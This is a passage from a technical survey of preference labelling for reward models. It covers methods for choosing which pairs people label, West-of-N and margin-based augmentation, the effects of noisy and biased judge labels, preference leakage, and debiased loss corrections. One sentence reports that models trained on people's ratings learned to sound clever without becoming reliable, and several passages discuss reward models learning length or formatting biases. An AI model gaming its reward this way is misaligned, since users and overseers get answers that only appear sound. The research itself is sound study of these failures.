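*PrivacyAlign* (2026) studies both uses of human labels for training assistants to protect sensitive information. Two to six annotators compared a pair of responses to each prompt, marked any leaks or missing information, and gave their reasons. In one version, the judge receives these annotations whenever it compares new responses to the same prompt. In the other, a generative reward model learns from all the annotations and then works without them, so it can judge responses to prompts that no annotator has seen.

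### Deciding which pairs people see

If people can label only a small share of the pairs, a developer must decide which ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for labels that conflict with the general pattern of the machine's choices. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then compute each pair's margin, which is the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o chose minus its score for the other response.

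Suppose GPT-4o usually favours accurate answers but was charmed by C and marked it as better than A. A reward model that has learned from all the labels will probably score A higher, which gives this pair a negative margin. The method sorts the pairs by margin and treats them differently:

- Pairs with high margins keep their machine labels.
- Pairs with the most negative margins have their labels reversed automatically, because the reward model contradicts them so strongly.
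- People label the pairs just above those, where the margin is low but the right answer is less clear.

The researchers trained the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels with the highest margins. They left out a band of doubtful machine labels, which they narrowed in later rounds as the data improved. They ran this process on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest.

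On Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labelled 7%. Choosing pairs in this way improved accuracy 15.9 times as much per human label as choosing them at random on the first dataset, and 5.3 times as much on the second.

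Careful selection alone was not enough. In a test that started from the labels of the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds without any human labels raised accuracy on the assistant data from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding human labels without repeating them or leaving out doubtful machine labels gave 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%. A few thousand corrections evidently have little influence on a reward model that is still learning from far more mistaken labels.

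Xu and colleagues used the datasets' existing human labels in these experiments instead of recruiting new annotators. They first trained a reward model on those labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels in the assistant data and 20% of those for summaries. They treated the resulting labels as the correct human answers, both to simulate human labelling and to measure accuracy. They made this change because the original labels contain many errors. On the assistant data, a policy trained on the altered labels beat the starting model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels.

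The change also made the task easier by removing many of the labels that a reward model finds hard to predict. The method sends pairs with hard-to-predict labels to people, and real annotators would disagree on many of them, so 6% to 7% is better read as the least human labelling that might be enough. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the finding that policies trained with the method won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model, while policies trained on all the "human" labels won 55.7%.

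*Skywork-Reward-V2* and *RLTHF* give nearly opposite advice about which pairs people should label. Skywork's annotators started with clear, factual pairs and used them to teach the judges, while *RLTHF* reserves people for doubtful ones. Whether a human label helps with a doubtful pair depends partly on why the pair is doubtful. It helps if a person knows something the judge doesn't, but adds little if people themselves disagree. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) breaks a judge's uncertainty into parts to decide which pairs experts should see, and *HyPAC* (2026) divides labelling between language models and people with a guaranteed limit on errors.

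In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider what to ask people as well as which cases to show them. A developer can spend a fixed budget on correct answers or on comparisons between machine-written answers. Their method learns how to divide the budget between the two, and they prove that its estimates approach the best possible precision as the dataset grows.

Budgets of this kind are easy to get wrong. The Skywork developers suggest adding up three costs:

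total = human price × gold pairs + judge price × silver pairs + checking price × automatically checked pairs

In their example, a budget of $50,000 is meant to cover 50,000 gold labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 silver labels at $0.05 each and several million automatic checks at $0.01 each. But the gold and silver sets cost $25,000 each, which uses the whole budget. Three million checks would bring the total to $80,000.

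### Whether leading laboratories still buy human preferences

If machine labels were enough, the companies with the best judge models would have little reason to pay people for labels. Lambert writes that academic studies find synthetic preference data about as good as human data, but that frontier laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. His claim about the laboratories is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and they publish few details of the data they buy.

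AI companies spend heavily on human work of all kinds. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of an American news report, attributes these figures to a financial document and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's customers. Around two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, including lawyers, doctors and writers who assess models' answers. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

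None of these sums covers preference pairs alone, and recent reporting suggests that comparisons are a shrinking part of the work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article about people who train AI for a living, describes a project in which several hundred workers wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. The article says AI companies wanted these lists because models trained on people's ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), on the Chinese market, also reports that demand has moved from labelling to tasks, simulated working environments and automatic checks.

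A judge model can apply a written list of criteria to any number of responses, so this work still guides machine labels. Laboratories may be buying fewer comparisons while depending as much as before on human judgement. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers that rate to teach and grade models, which suggests that laboratories want expertise in particular.

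## What ranking, pair selection and distillation each contribute

Augmentation usually adds pairs, uses a ranking step to choose the responses in them, and takes the labels from a teacher model. Any of these changes could explain an improvement in the reward model. Experiments that keep the number of pairs constant suggest that extra machine-labelled pairs can be useless or slightly harmful on their own, and that much of the gain depends on which responses the pairs contain.

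### Ranking with the number of pairs held constant

The clearest comparison comes from Pace and colleagues, who trained four reward models on Reddit summaries. All four learned from the same half of the human-labelled pairs, and three also trained on an equal share of synthetic pairs built from the prompts in the other half. In plain self-training, the teacher labelled two random responses to each prompt. In the other two versions, the teacher ranked 64 responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired the best with either a random one or, in the West-of-N method, the worst.

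| Training data | Accuracy on human labels | Accuracy where annotators were confident | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| With plain self-training | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| With best against random | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| With best against worst | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

The win rates in the last column come from a separate rater model, trained on held-out human labels, that compared each reward model's pick with a single ordinary response. With about 1,000 prompts, each win rate could be off by roughly two points, so only pairing the best response with the worst clearly beats using human pairs alone.

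Plain self-training added as many pairs as West-of-N, from the same prompts, but accuracy fell. West-of-N ended 2.3 points higher in accuracy and 5.4 points higher in win rate than self-training, so the difference came from ranking and selection. Longer training can't explain it, because every model was limited to 20,000 steps of eight pairs each.

It is harder to tell why the selected pairs were better. Pace and colleagues attribute this to their labels being correct more often. That is surely part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the third row. If the teacher's error has half the standard deviation of the responses' quality, as in the earlier example of selection errors, the teacher would label about 85% of random pairs correctly, more than 95% of best-against-random pairs and nearly all best-against-worst pairs. If only correct labels mattered, best against random should have been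 more accurate than plain self-training, but it scored 0.7 points lower. The gap is small and each figure appears to come from one training run, so it could be due to chance.

The choice of rejected response also changes what the reward model learns. Pukdee and colleagues worked out the scores that training would produce with a perfect labeller and unlimited data, if the rejected response came from a separate draw. Let F be the share of the policy's responses that a given response beats. When the policy can write a great many different responses, their result reduces to:

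best against random: score = (N − 1) ln F + constant

best against worst: score = (N − 1) ln(F / (1 − F)) + constant

Both formulas rank every response correctly, but they space the scores differently. The margin between a response that beats 99% of the others and one that beats 90% is 0.10 × (N − 1) under the upper formula and 2.40 × (N − 1) under the lower one, about 25 times as wide. Between responses that beat 10% and 1% of the others, the margins are nearly equal, at 2.30 × (N − 1) and 2.40 × (N − 1). The margins differ at the top because a rejected response picked at random is often good, so both strong responses are regularly the rejected one, whereas the worst response in a pool is almost never good.

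Pairing the best response with the worst may have had the higher win rate because a best-of-64 test requires the reward model to tell good responses apart. A real reward model trains on limited data and never reaches the margins in the formulas, which would exceed 100 at N = 64. In practice, the chosen and rejected responses also come from the same pool, but Pukdee and colleagues prove that this matters less as N grows.

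The comparison doesn't separate the effects of three differences: West-of-N pairs have more accurate labels, wider gaps in quality and more examples of the very best responses, which the reward model has to pick out in the best-of-64 test. Separating these effects would require another version with correctly labelled random pairs. The closest substitute is ordinary human pairs. Pace and colleagues cite a gain of about one point from doubling the human data, compared with 1.6 points for West-of-N in the table, so correct labels on ordinary pairs might account for a good part of the gain.

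The result also didn't carry over well to another laboratory's experiments. In the RMBoost tests, which were small, adding West-of-N pairs to human ones reduced accuracy on factual questions and barely changed it on summaries.

### Larger pools and stricter filters

Pace and colleagues also varied N but kept the mix of human and synthetic pairs the same. With N = 2, which is plain self-training, the reward model got worse. As N grew, the reward model soon outperformed the one trained on human pairs alone, and it kept improving up to N = 64.

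The labels also improved as N increased. GPT-4 agreed with more of them, and eventually agreed with them more often than with labels that human annotators had been confident about. This agreement shows that the pairs were easy as well as correctly labelled. It is limited evidence of a good teacher, because any competent judge will prefer an excellent summary to a terrible one.

A larger pool has a drawback: its best and worst responses are less typical of the policy. Even at N = 64, the policy was orders of magnitude more likely to write them than the responses in the human dataset, which came from other models. Pace and colleagues think this closeness to the policy explains part of the gain, and their results with two filters give some support for that. One filter kept the pairs about which the teacher was most confident, and the other kept the pairs the policy was most likely to have written.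 Both improved the reward model further. The confidence filter raised accuracy on human labels more, but the likelihood filter led the reward model to pick better responses in the best-of-64 test.

Repeating the whole procedure had a similar effect. Pace and colleagues started each new round from the previous round's reward model, using new responses from a policy trained between rounds. Accuracy gains on the human pairs shrank, but the best-of-64 picks kept improving. The human pairs compare responses that the policy would rarely generate, so a reward model can improve on the policy's responses without improving on those pairs.

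West-of-N ranking also improved reward models whose starting labels weren't human, both those trained on machine-labelled pairs and those trained on pairs from contrasting prompts. Judge labels combined with West-of-N, with no human pairs in the training data, performed about as well as human data alone. The gains were smaller where the teacher was less accurate, as on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, where it ordered only 66.9% of human pairs correctly, so ranking amplifies what the teacher has already learned and can't do much for a poor teacher.

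It is less clear which part of self-training with a confidence threshold matters, because He et al. used a threshold of 0.8 throughout and didn't compare it with others. They also didn't test training on every pseudo-label, relying on earlier work to argue that it wouldn't help.

Of about 656,000 unlabelled pairs, the Llama-3-8B model kept 51,000 in the first round, 247,000 in the second and 308,000 in the third. Most of the improvement in accuracy came in the first round, with the smallest set, which suggests that a modest number of confident pairs is enough for much of the gain. But each round also relabelled everything with a better model, so label quality rose along with the number of pairs. A fair test would also train on 51,000 randomly chosen pseudo-labelled pairs.

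### How a student can match its teacher

West-of-N is also a form of distillation, because the teacher is pairwise and the student is pointwise. On Reddit summaries, a pairwise model trained on half of the human data got 72.5% of held-out pairs right, while a pointwise model trained on the same data got 70.9%. West-of-N training raised the pointwise student to 72.5%, matching the pairwise model while keeping the pointwise form that reinforcement learning needs.

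The other results suggest that West-of-N did more than transfer the pairwise model's knowledge to a pointwise model. Plain self-training also used a teacher's labels, but its student got worse, so the transfer depended on selecting the right pairs. A pairwise teacher brought larger gains than a pointwise one, which fits with the pairwise teacher's labels being more accurate when evaluated with GPT-4. Better labels and better pairs both seem to be necessary.

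A student can match or outperform its teacher even when the teacher's labels contain errors, because it doesn't have to copy every label. Suppose that 100 pairs differ mainly in whether one response contains an invented quotation, and that the teacher picks the honest response in 70 of them. If the 30 mistakes follow no pattern, the student can't reproduce them with a simple rule. The best fit to the labels is a moderate preference for honesty, and a student that applies it ranks all 100 pairs correctly.

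A pointwise student also has to give each response one score, so it can't reproduce circular preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It has to disagree with at least one of them, and the other training pairs influence which. The student in West-of-N has two further advantages, because it trains on the human pairs as well as the teacher's, and the teacher's pairs are limited to ones that are easy to label correctly.

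None of this helps with errors that follow a pattern. If the teacher's 30 mistakes all favor the longer response, the student can learn to reward length and will then repeat those mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' student similarly learned to reward style from GPT-4o's verdicts. Richer signals from the same teacher partly corrected this, so the information the teacher gives about each pair can matter as much as which pairs it labels.

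In a more striking case of a model surpassing its teacher, He and colleagues trained PairRM, a small reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, only on its own confident labels for pairs from a public dataset. Its RewardBench average rose from 58.0% to 68.7% after one round and to 70.1% after three. Nearly all of the first gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 39.8% to 84.1%, while accuracy on hard chat questions fell from 53.3% to 43.2%. He and colleagues suggest that the new data filled a gap in the model's safety training. But because the model produced the labels itself, a single change in its tendencies, such as a stronger preference for refusals, could also cause a jump in one category.

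### The case for close pairs

West-of-N and confidence thresholds both favour pairs whose order is obvious. Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, argue for the opposite. A reward model already ranks the obvious pairs correctly, so they put their effort into pairs with margins near zero. Their method works in rounds:

1. Score all the human-labelled pairs with the current reward model and compute each margin.
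2. Divide a fixed budget of paraphrases among the pairs, giving more to those with margins near zero.
3. Use a small language model to paraphrase the chosen and rejected responses. Each version of the chosen response then forms a pair with each version of the rejected one, under the original label.
4. Train the reward model on the old and new pairs, then repeat.

The share of the budget that a pair receives is:

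share = exp(−τ × |margin|) / (sum of exp(−τ × |margin|) over all pairs)

Here τ controls how strongly the method favours close pairs. If the method generates two paraphrases of response A to the Moon prompt and one of response D, there are three versions of A and two of D, which make six pairs, five of them new.

In the experiments, τ was 0.1 and the budget was 2,000 paraphrases for 1,000 pairs. These settings favour close pairs only mildly. If half the pairs had a margin of 0 and the other half a margin of 3, the close pairs would get 2.3 paraphrases each and the clear ones 1.7. The formula also ignores the sign of the margin, so a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly by a wide margin gets as few paraphrases as one it ranks correctly by the same margin.

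The theoretical argument concerns the curvature of the pairwise logistic loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes with the margin. If p is the probability the reward model gives to the chosen response, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and only 0.05 at a margin of 3. In ordinary statistics, higher curvature means the data gives more precise estimates of a model's parameters.

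Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features of the response. They assume that every original pair has a margin of at least m₁ and every added pair a margin of at most m₂, which is smaller. They also assume that the differences in features between chosen and rejected responses, measured by their average squares and products, are at least b times as large in the added pairs, in every direction. If c(m) is the curvature at margin m and a is the share of original pairs in the mixture, then:

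curvature of mixture ≥ [a + (1 − a) × b × c(m₂)/c(m₁)] × curvature of original data

The proof bounds the curvature from the original and added pairs separately. Curvature falls as the margin widens, so the original pairs contribute at most c(m₁) times their feature differences, while the added pairs contribute at least c(m₂) times theirs. The assumption about b relates the two sets of feature differences. With m₁ = 2, m₂ = 0.5 and b = 1, the ratio of curvatures is 2.24, and an equal mix of original and added pairs has at least 1.62 times the curvature of the original data.

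The guarantee depends heavily on b. Responses that receive similar scores are often similar in other ways, so their feature differences tend to be small as well. If the differences in close pairs were half as large, b would be 0.25 and the factor would drop to 0.78, which guarantees no improvement. The theorem's assumption about margins also fits the method poorly, because it rules out close pairs in the original data, and the method works by finding them there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this assumption a simplification and describe the close pairs as outliers.

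A more basic problem is that curvature measures information only when each label is a separate observation, and a paraphrased pair's label is copied from the original. If the annotator was wrong about A and D, all five new pairs have the same wrong label. Even if the annotator was right, a clumsy paraphrase can reverse the order of two responses that were close in quality, which makes the copied label wrong.

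The later version of *MARS* (2026) adds a second criterion, the semantic distance between responses, to sharpen the contrast between chosen and rejected. This should help with the weakness in the theorem, since two responses can receive similar scores and still differ greatly in meaning. It also partly returns the method to clear contrasts. *MARS* reports improvements over existing methods in this version, on several datasets and on the benchmarks RewardBench and AlpacaEval.

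In the first version's experiments, the researchers trained small DeBERTa reward models on 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets. MARS, the margin-based method, had the highest accuracy on all three. They then used each reward model to train two policies of about a billion parameters, and a small Qwen model judged the results. Policies trained with MARS won 52% to 62% of comparisons with those trained with West-of-N. Against uniform augmentation, which spreads the same kind of paraphrases evenly, they won 51% to 53% in five cases and 58% in the sixth.

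The comparison with uniform augmentation is more informative, because both methods add paraphrases and differ only in where they add them. All six results favour MARS, but most of the margins are too narrow for even 1,000 comparisons to distinguish reliably from an even split. The comparison with West-of-N puts that method at a disadvantage, because its labels are only as good as its teacher, and 1,000 pairs are very few for training one. Pace and colleagues started with roughly 30 times as many pairs on Reddit summaries.

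### Whether the source of the label explains the disagreement

Selecting confident pairs may not help when the labels come from humans. Pace and colleagues report that when Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, filtering human-labelled pairs by confidence made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues' own filter, applied to synthetic pairs on the same kind of data, improved the reward model. They offer two possible reasons for the difference. Filtering human pairs shrinks a dataset that is expensive to replace, whereas a developer can always generate more synthetic pairs. A human label on a close pair may also still be useful, because people are a better guide to human preferences than the teacher is.

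An example shows why the second reason is plausible. Suppose that people prefer concise answers to detailed ones 60% of the time on some type of question. Human labels on 100 such pairs will split about 60 to 40, and a reward model trained on them will learn a slight preference for conciseness. A teacher that has learned the same preference will choose the concise answer all 100 times if nothing else separates the responses, so its hard labels turn a slight preference into an absolute one. If the teacher wrongly estimates the figure at 45%, it will choose the detailed answer all 100 times. The teacher's labels also add no new evidence about what people want, as human labels would, because they only reproduce what it has already learned.

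The methods therefore disagree less than they appear to. West-of-N and the method of He and colleagues avoid close pairs because a machine would have to label them, while MARS concentrates on close pairs that people have already labelled. RLTHF, from the previous section, combines the two approaches. Its accuracy hardly improved without human labels on the doubtful pairs, as one would expect if the source of the label matters most for those pairs, although that experiment used simulated human labels.

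Dataset size remains another possible explanation. Ruling it out would require filtering human-labelled and machine-labelled pairs separately by confidence, and replacing each discarded pair with a confident one to keep the dataset size fixed. Confidence also means different things for the two kinds of label. An annotator can be unsure because two summaries are equally good, while a teacher model can have low confidence because its training data contained nothing like them.

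Another reason to keep some close pairs is that a reward model can overfit to pairs with a strong preference, even when every label is correct. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated the strength of preference in each pair. Training loss fell faster on the strongest 10% than on the rest, but validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. Soft labels helped the reward model learn from these strong pairs. *APLOT* (2025) describes a similar concern but changes the loss instead of the data. The loss requires a different margin for each pair, depending on how similar the responses are in meaning and how far apart the model scores them, so that training concentrates on the harder pairs.

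West-of-N data consists entirely of pairs with strong preferences, so a reward model trained on it should be prone to this kind of overfitting. The equal share of ordinary human pairs in the mixture may be what prevents it.

Filtering by confidence has a sound basis, at least for labels from a judge model. *CAMEL* reports that the gap between a judge's log-probabilities for its two possible verdicts correlates strongly with whether the verdict is correct. *CAMEL* uses this gap to decide when the judge should re-evaluate a pair, which is an alternative to discarding it. A developer could have the judge re-evaluate pairs with a small gap and send people only the pairs that remain uncertain.

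### Pair choice when there is no reward model

Much of the research on wide and narrow margins concerns direct preference optimization, and its findings may not apply to reward models. A reward model has to score whatever the policy generates, including bad responses, so it benefits from training on them, whereas a policy trained directly on the pairs gains little from learning to avoid responses it would rarely generate.

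This may be why best-against-worst pairs can stop helping. In experiments with four models on AlpacaEval 2, training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced worse policies as the number of samples grew. The researchers compared 21 ways of pairing seven points on the reward distribution and found that the choice of rejected response was crucial. Rejected responses worked best when they came from two standard deviations below the mean instead of the very bottom.

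If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of about 30 samples is on average two standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 64 is about 2.3 below. West-of-N's pools of 64 therefore go only a little past two standard deviations. Pace and colleagues found no decline, but that doesn't show that a reward model would keep improving with pools of several hundred.

Ru, Huang and Zhang, in *RMO*, also argue that the problem lies in the distribution of margins, which they say can give direct preference optimization too weak a signal, so they reshape it. A margin can be explicit, the difference between two scores from a reward model, or implicit, a difference computed from the probabilities that the policy gives to the responses. The policy may still have something to learn from a pair that the reward model ranks easily, and Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward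 Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, found that the two margins often give contradictory assessments of the same data.

Filtering can also make little difference to a policy. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tests a related training method, Direct Nash Optimization, with minimum gaps of one to five points between the ratings of the two responses. Raising the minimum from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and was highest at a minimum gap of three.

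Cutting the data 82-fold therefore barely hurt the results, which suggests that most of the pairs with small gaps were redundant. But raising the minimum gap also increased the share of chosen responses written by a stronger teacher model, from about 30% to 35–38%, and reduced the number of training updates the policy received. Every run used some filter, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of having one.

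## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Filtering by confidence removes a judge's low-confidence labels but keeps the wrong labels it gave with high confidence. The harm from these remaining errors depends on whether they follow a pattern.

### Errors without a pattern

Suppose that people prefer response A, the plain explanation of the Moon's phases, to response D, the very short one, 90% of the time. A fault in the pipeline then swaps one label in five at random. A ends up as the chosen response if people preferred it and the label survived, or if they preferred D and the fault swapped the label:

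0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Given enough such labels, the fitted margin falls from ln(0.9/0.1), which is 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), which is 1.05. A still scores higher than D. For any true preference p and flip rate f:

observed preference − 0.5 = (1 − 2f) × (p − 0.5)

Random flips move every preference probability towards 0.5, but never past it, as long as the flip rate f is below one half and doesn't depend on what the responses contain. More labels therefore help. If a single noisy label favours response A 74% of the time, the majority of 25 such labels favours A more than 99% of the time.

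Wrong labels distort the spacing of the scores more than their order. If people preferred A to B 99% of the time, the margin between their scores should be 4.60, but a model trained on the noisy labels would learn a margin of only 1.35, barely more than it would learn for a 90% preference.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on each. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 models kept at least 90% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5, as the formula implies. The worst model kept only 79%, a loss that would take a model from 70% accuracy to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The formula assumes unlimited data, and a real dataset may have too few pairs to average out the noise.

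### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose a judge shares people's preferences but adds 1 to the margin in favor of the longer response for every extra hundred words. People prefer A 90% of the time to a version padded with 300 more words, which is a margin of 2.20. The judge's margin for A is 2.20 − 3, or −0.80, so it picks A only 31% of the time.

A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by learning the bonus:

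learned score = people's score + 1 × length in hundreds of words

Collecting more labels from this judge makes the problem worse. The judge chooses A in 31% of single labels, but the majority of 25 labels is for A only about 2% of the time. With a hundred times as many labels, the reward model estimates the length bonus about ten times as precisely, but the estimate settles at 1 instead of the correct value of 0. Held-out accuracy won't reveal the error if the same judge labelled the test pairs.

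### Biases in current judges

A judge's preference for one position does less damage than you would expect from its size. A pointwise reward model isn't shown which response the judge read first, so if the developer shuffles the order, labels based on position act like randomly flipped labels.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, showing them each pair of MT-Bench responses in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first response half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from half, and Qwen 3 8B, the most biased, was 19 points away. If Qwen decided some pairs purely by position and judged the rest without bias, it would have decided 38% of pairs by position. Half of those verdicts would be wrong, a flip rate of about 19%. Qwen also scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with its own earlier verdicts,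 so repeating the question wouldn't have exposed the bias. Newer models aren't always less biased, as GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was 8 points away from half.

Length and style are more dangerous because they are present in the reward model's input. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) isolated each using pairs of responses that should have tied. In the length pairs, the longer response added only filler. In the style pairs, both responses had the same content, but one used markdown headings and lists and the other was plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer or formatted response, minus the share on which it preferred the other. Five judges appear in both studies.

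| Judge | Position, distance from half (Norman and colleagues) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Length bias (Soumik) | Markdown bias (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

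The two studies tested length differently, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they used ordinary answers, which also differ in quality. Soumik measured how a judge responds when answers differ only in length, which is closer to the bonus in the worked example. Both studies used few prompt designs, and Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning in models that normally use it, so a judge's bias could differ in another pipeline.

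Markdown might simply be easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered markdown bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No remedy lowered length bias in every judge.

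Human labels contain patterns too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer response matches about 57% of human choices in two large datasets. Longer answers are sometimes better, so only part of this pattern is error, but it weakens Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels have low bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that correcting one bias can push training towards others. A reward model that can no longer reward length might reward lists instead, since long answers often contain them.

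### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour models that learned from it or from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small language model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other.

The leakage score compares a copy's win rate under the judge it learned from with its average win rate under that judge and the other copy's judge. If each judge gives its own copy 60% of the wins, the other judge gives that copy 40%. The average is 50%, so the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. With Mistral-7B as the small model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score uses no human verdicts, so it can show that each judge favours its own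 copy more than the other judge does, but not which judge is right.

The problem shrinks when the models are less closely related. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges with other models from the same series, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%, and with models from older series it fell to 2.8%. The training method also mattered, with a score of 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preference labels for direct preference optimization. This setup is closer to how augmentation uses a judge, so the higher figures probably overstate the problem for a pipeline in which the judge labels responses but doesn't write them.

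Much of the leakage comes from surface features. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were about as accurate as chance at recognising their copies' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three copies' answers apart was right 82% of the time.

Leakage makes a related judge, such as GPT-4o in the *RM-Distiller* experiments, a poor check on a finished policy. Prompts meant to reduce the judge's bias don't seem to fix this. Using human verdicts as the standard, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model's answer than an unrelated one's. The difference was 17.8 points without such a prompt and 18.3 with one. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3.

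### Correcting machine labels with a small human set

The same idea can correct the training loss. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, assume that a judge labels every pair and that people also label a random sample of them. The corrected loss is:

average loss with judge labels, over all pairs
+ average of (loss with human label − loss with judge label), over the human sample

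Reordering the terms shows why this is unbiased:

average loss with human labels, over the human sample
+ (average loss with judge labels, over all pairs − average loss with judge labels, over the human sample)

On average over random samples, the first line equals the loss you would get with human labels on every pair. The second line is the difference between two estimates of the same quantity, so it averages to zero no matter how bad the judge is.

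The correction can also be written as a new target for each pair, because the logistic loss is linear in its label. Let a label of 1 mean that A is better and 0 that it is worse. Pairs outside the human sample keep the judge's label. For n pairs, of which people label m, the target for a pair in the sample is:

target = judge label + (n/m) × (human label − judge label)

If people label a quarter of the pairs, n/m is 4. Suppose A is better in four similar pairs, but the judge always picks B because it is longer. A person labels one of the four, and its target becomes 0 + 4 × (1 − 0), or 4. As with soft labels, the slope of the loss is the predicted probability minus the target. At a predicted probability of 0.5, the slope is 0.5 for each of the three uncorrected pairs and −3.5 for the corrected one. The slopes add up to −2, the same total that four correct labels would give.

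These large targets also add variance, because a few human labels, with whatever noise they contain, now speak for many pairs. If the judge is nearly perfect, the correction removes little bias and may only add noise. If the judge is poor, its labels can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Let V be the variance of the loss with human labels, assume that it is the same with judge labels, and let r be the correlation between the two losses. Then:

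variance of corrected loss = (V/m) × [1 − (1 − m/n) × (2r − 1)]

Human labels alone would give a variance of V/m, so adding the judge's labels reduces variance only if r is above 0.5. At the start of training, when the model gives every pair a probability near 0.5, the same calculation for the slopes gives a threshold of roughly 75% agreement between the judge and people.

Pham and colleagues tested the method on image generators, not language models, and used direct preference optimization instead of training a reward model. Its loss has the same form as the pairwise logistic loss, so the method should carry over to reward models, but their experiments don't show how well. They combined 1,250 human-labelled pairs with 3,750 pairs labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text. Its labels agreed with human labels about 83% of the time on one dataset and 93% on the other. They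 drew half of each training batch from the human-labelled pairs, which lowered the factor n/m from 4 to 2. The table gives scores from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people will like.

| Agreement and image generator | 1,250 human labels only | Mixed, uncorrected | Mixed, corrected | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
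| 83%, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| 93%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.71 | 21.61 |
| 93%, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

At 83% agreement, training with the correction roughly matched training on four times as many human labels. In the first row, adding uncorrected machine labels did slightly worse than leaving them out. At 93%, the correction added 0.02 to 0.03, not much more than the variation between runs. The two agreement rates come from different datasets, so agreement may not be the only reason the correction's effect differed.

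PickScore had also selected the training pairs, but the correction still helped without that selection. About 20 human raters also preferred the corrected model's images to the uncorrected model's, in 54.1% of non-tied comparisons overall and 57.3% for visual quality.

The added variance seems to show up when the labels are pure noise. With half of the machine labels flipped at random, the corrected model scored 21.65, better than the uncorrected model's 21.56 but worse than the 21.76 from human labels alone. The correction helped most when the errors had a pattern, such as favouring animated images over photographic ones.

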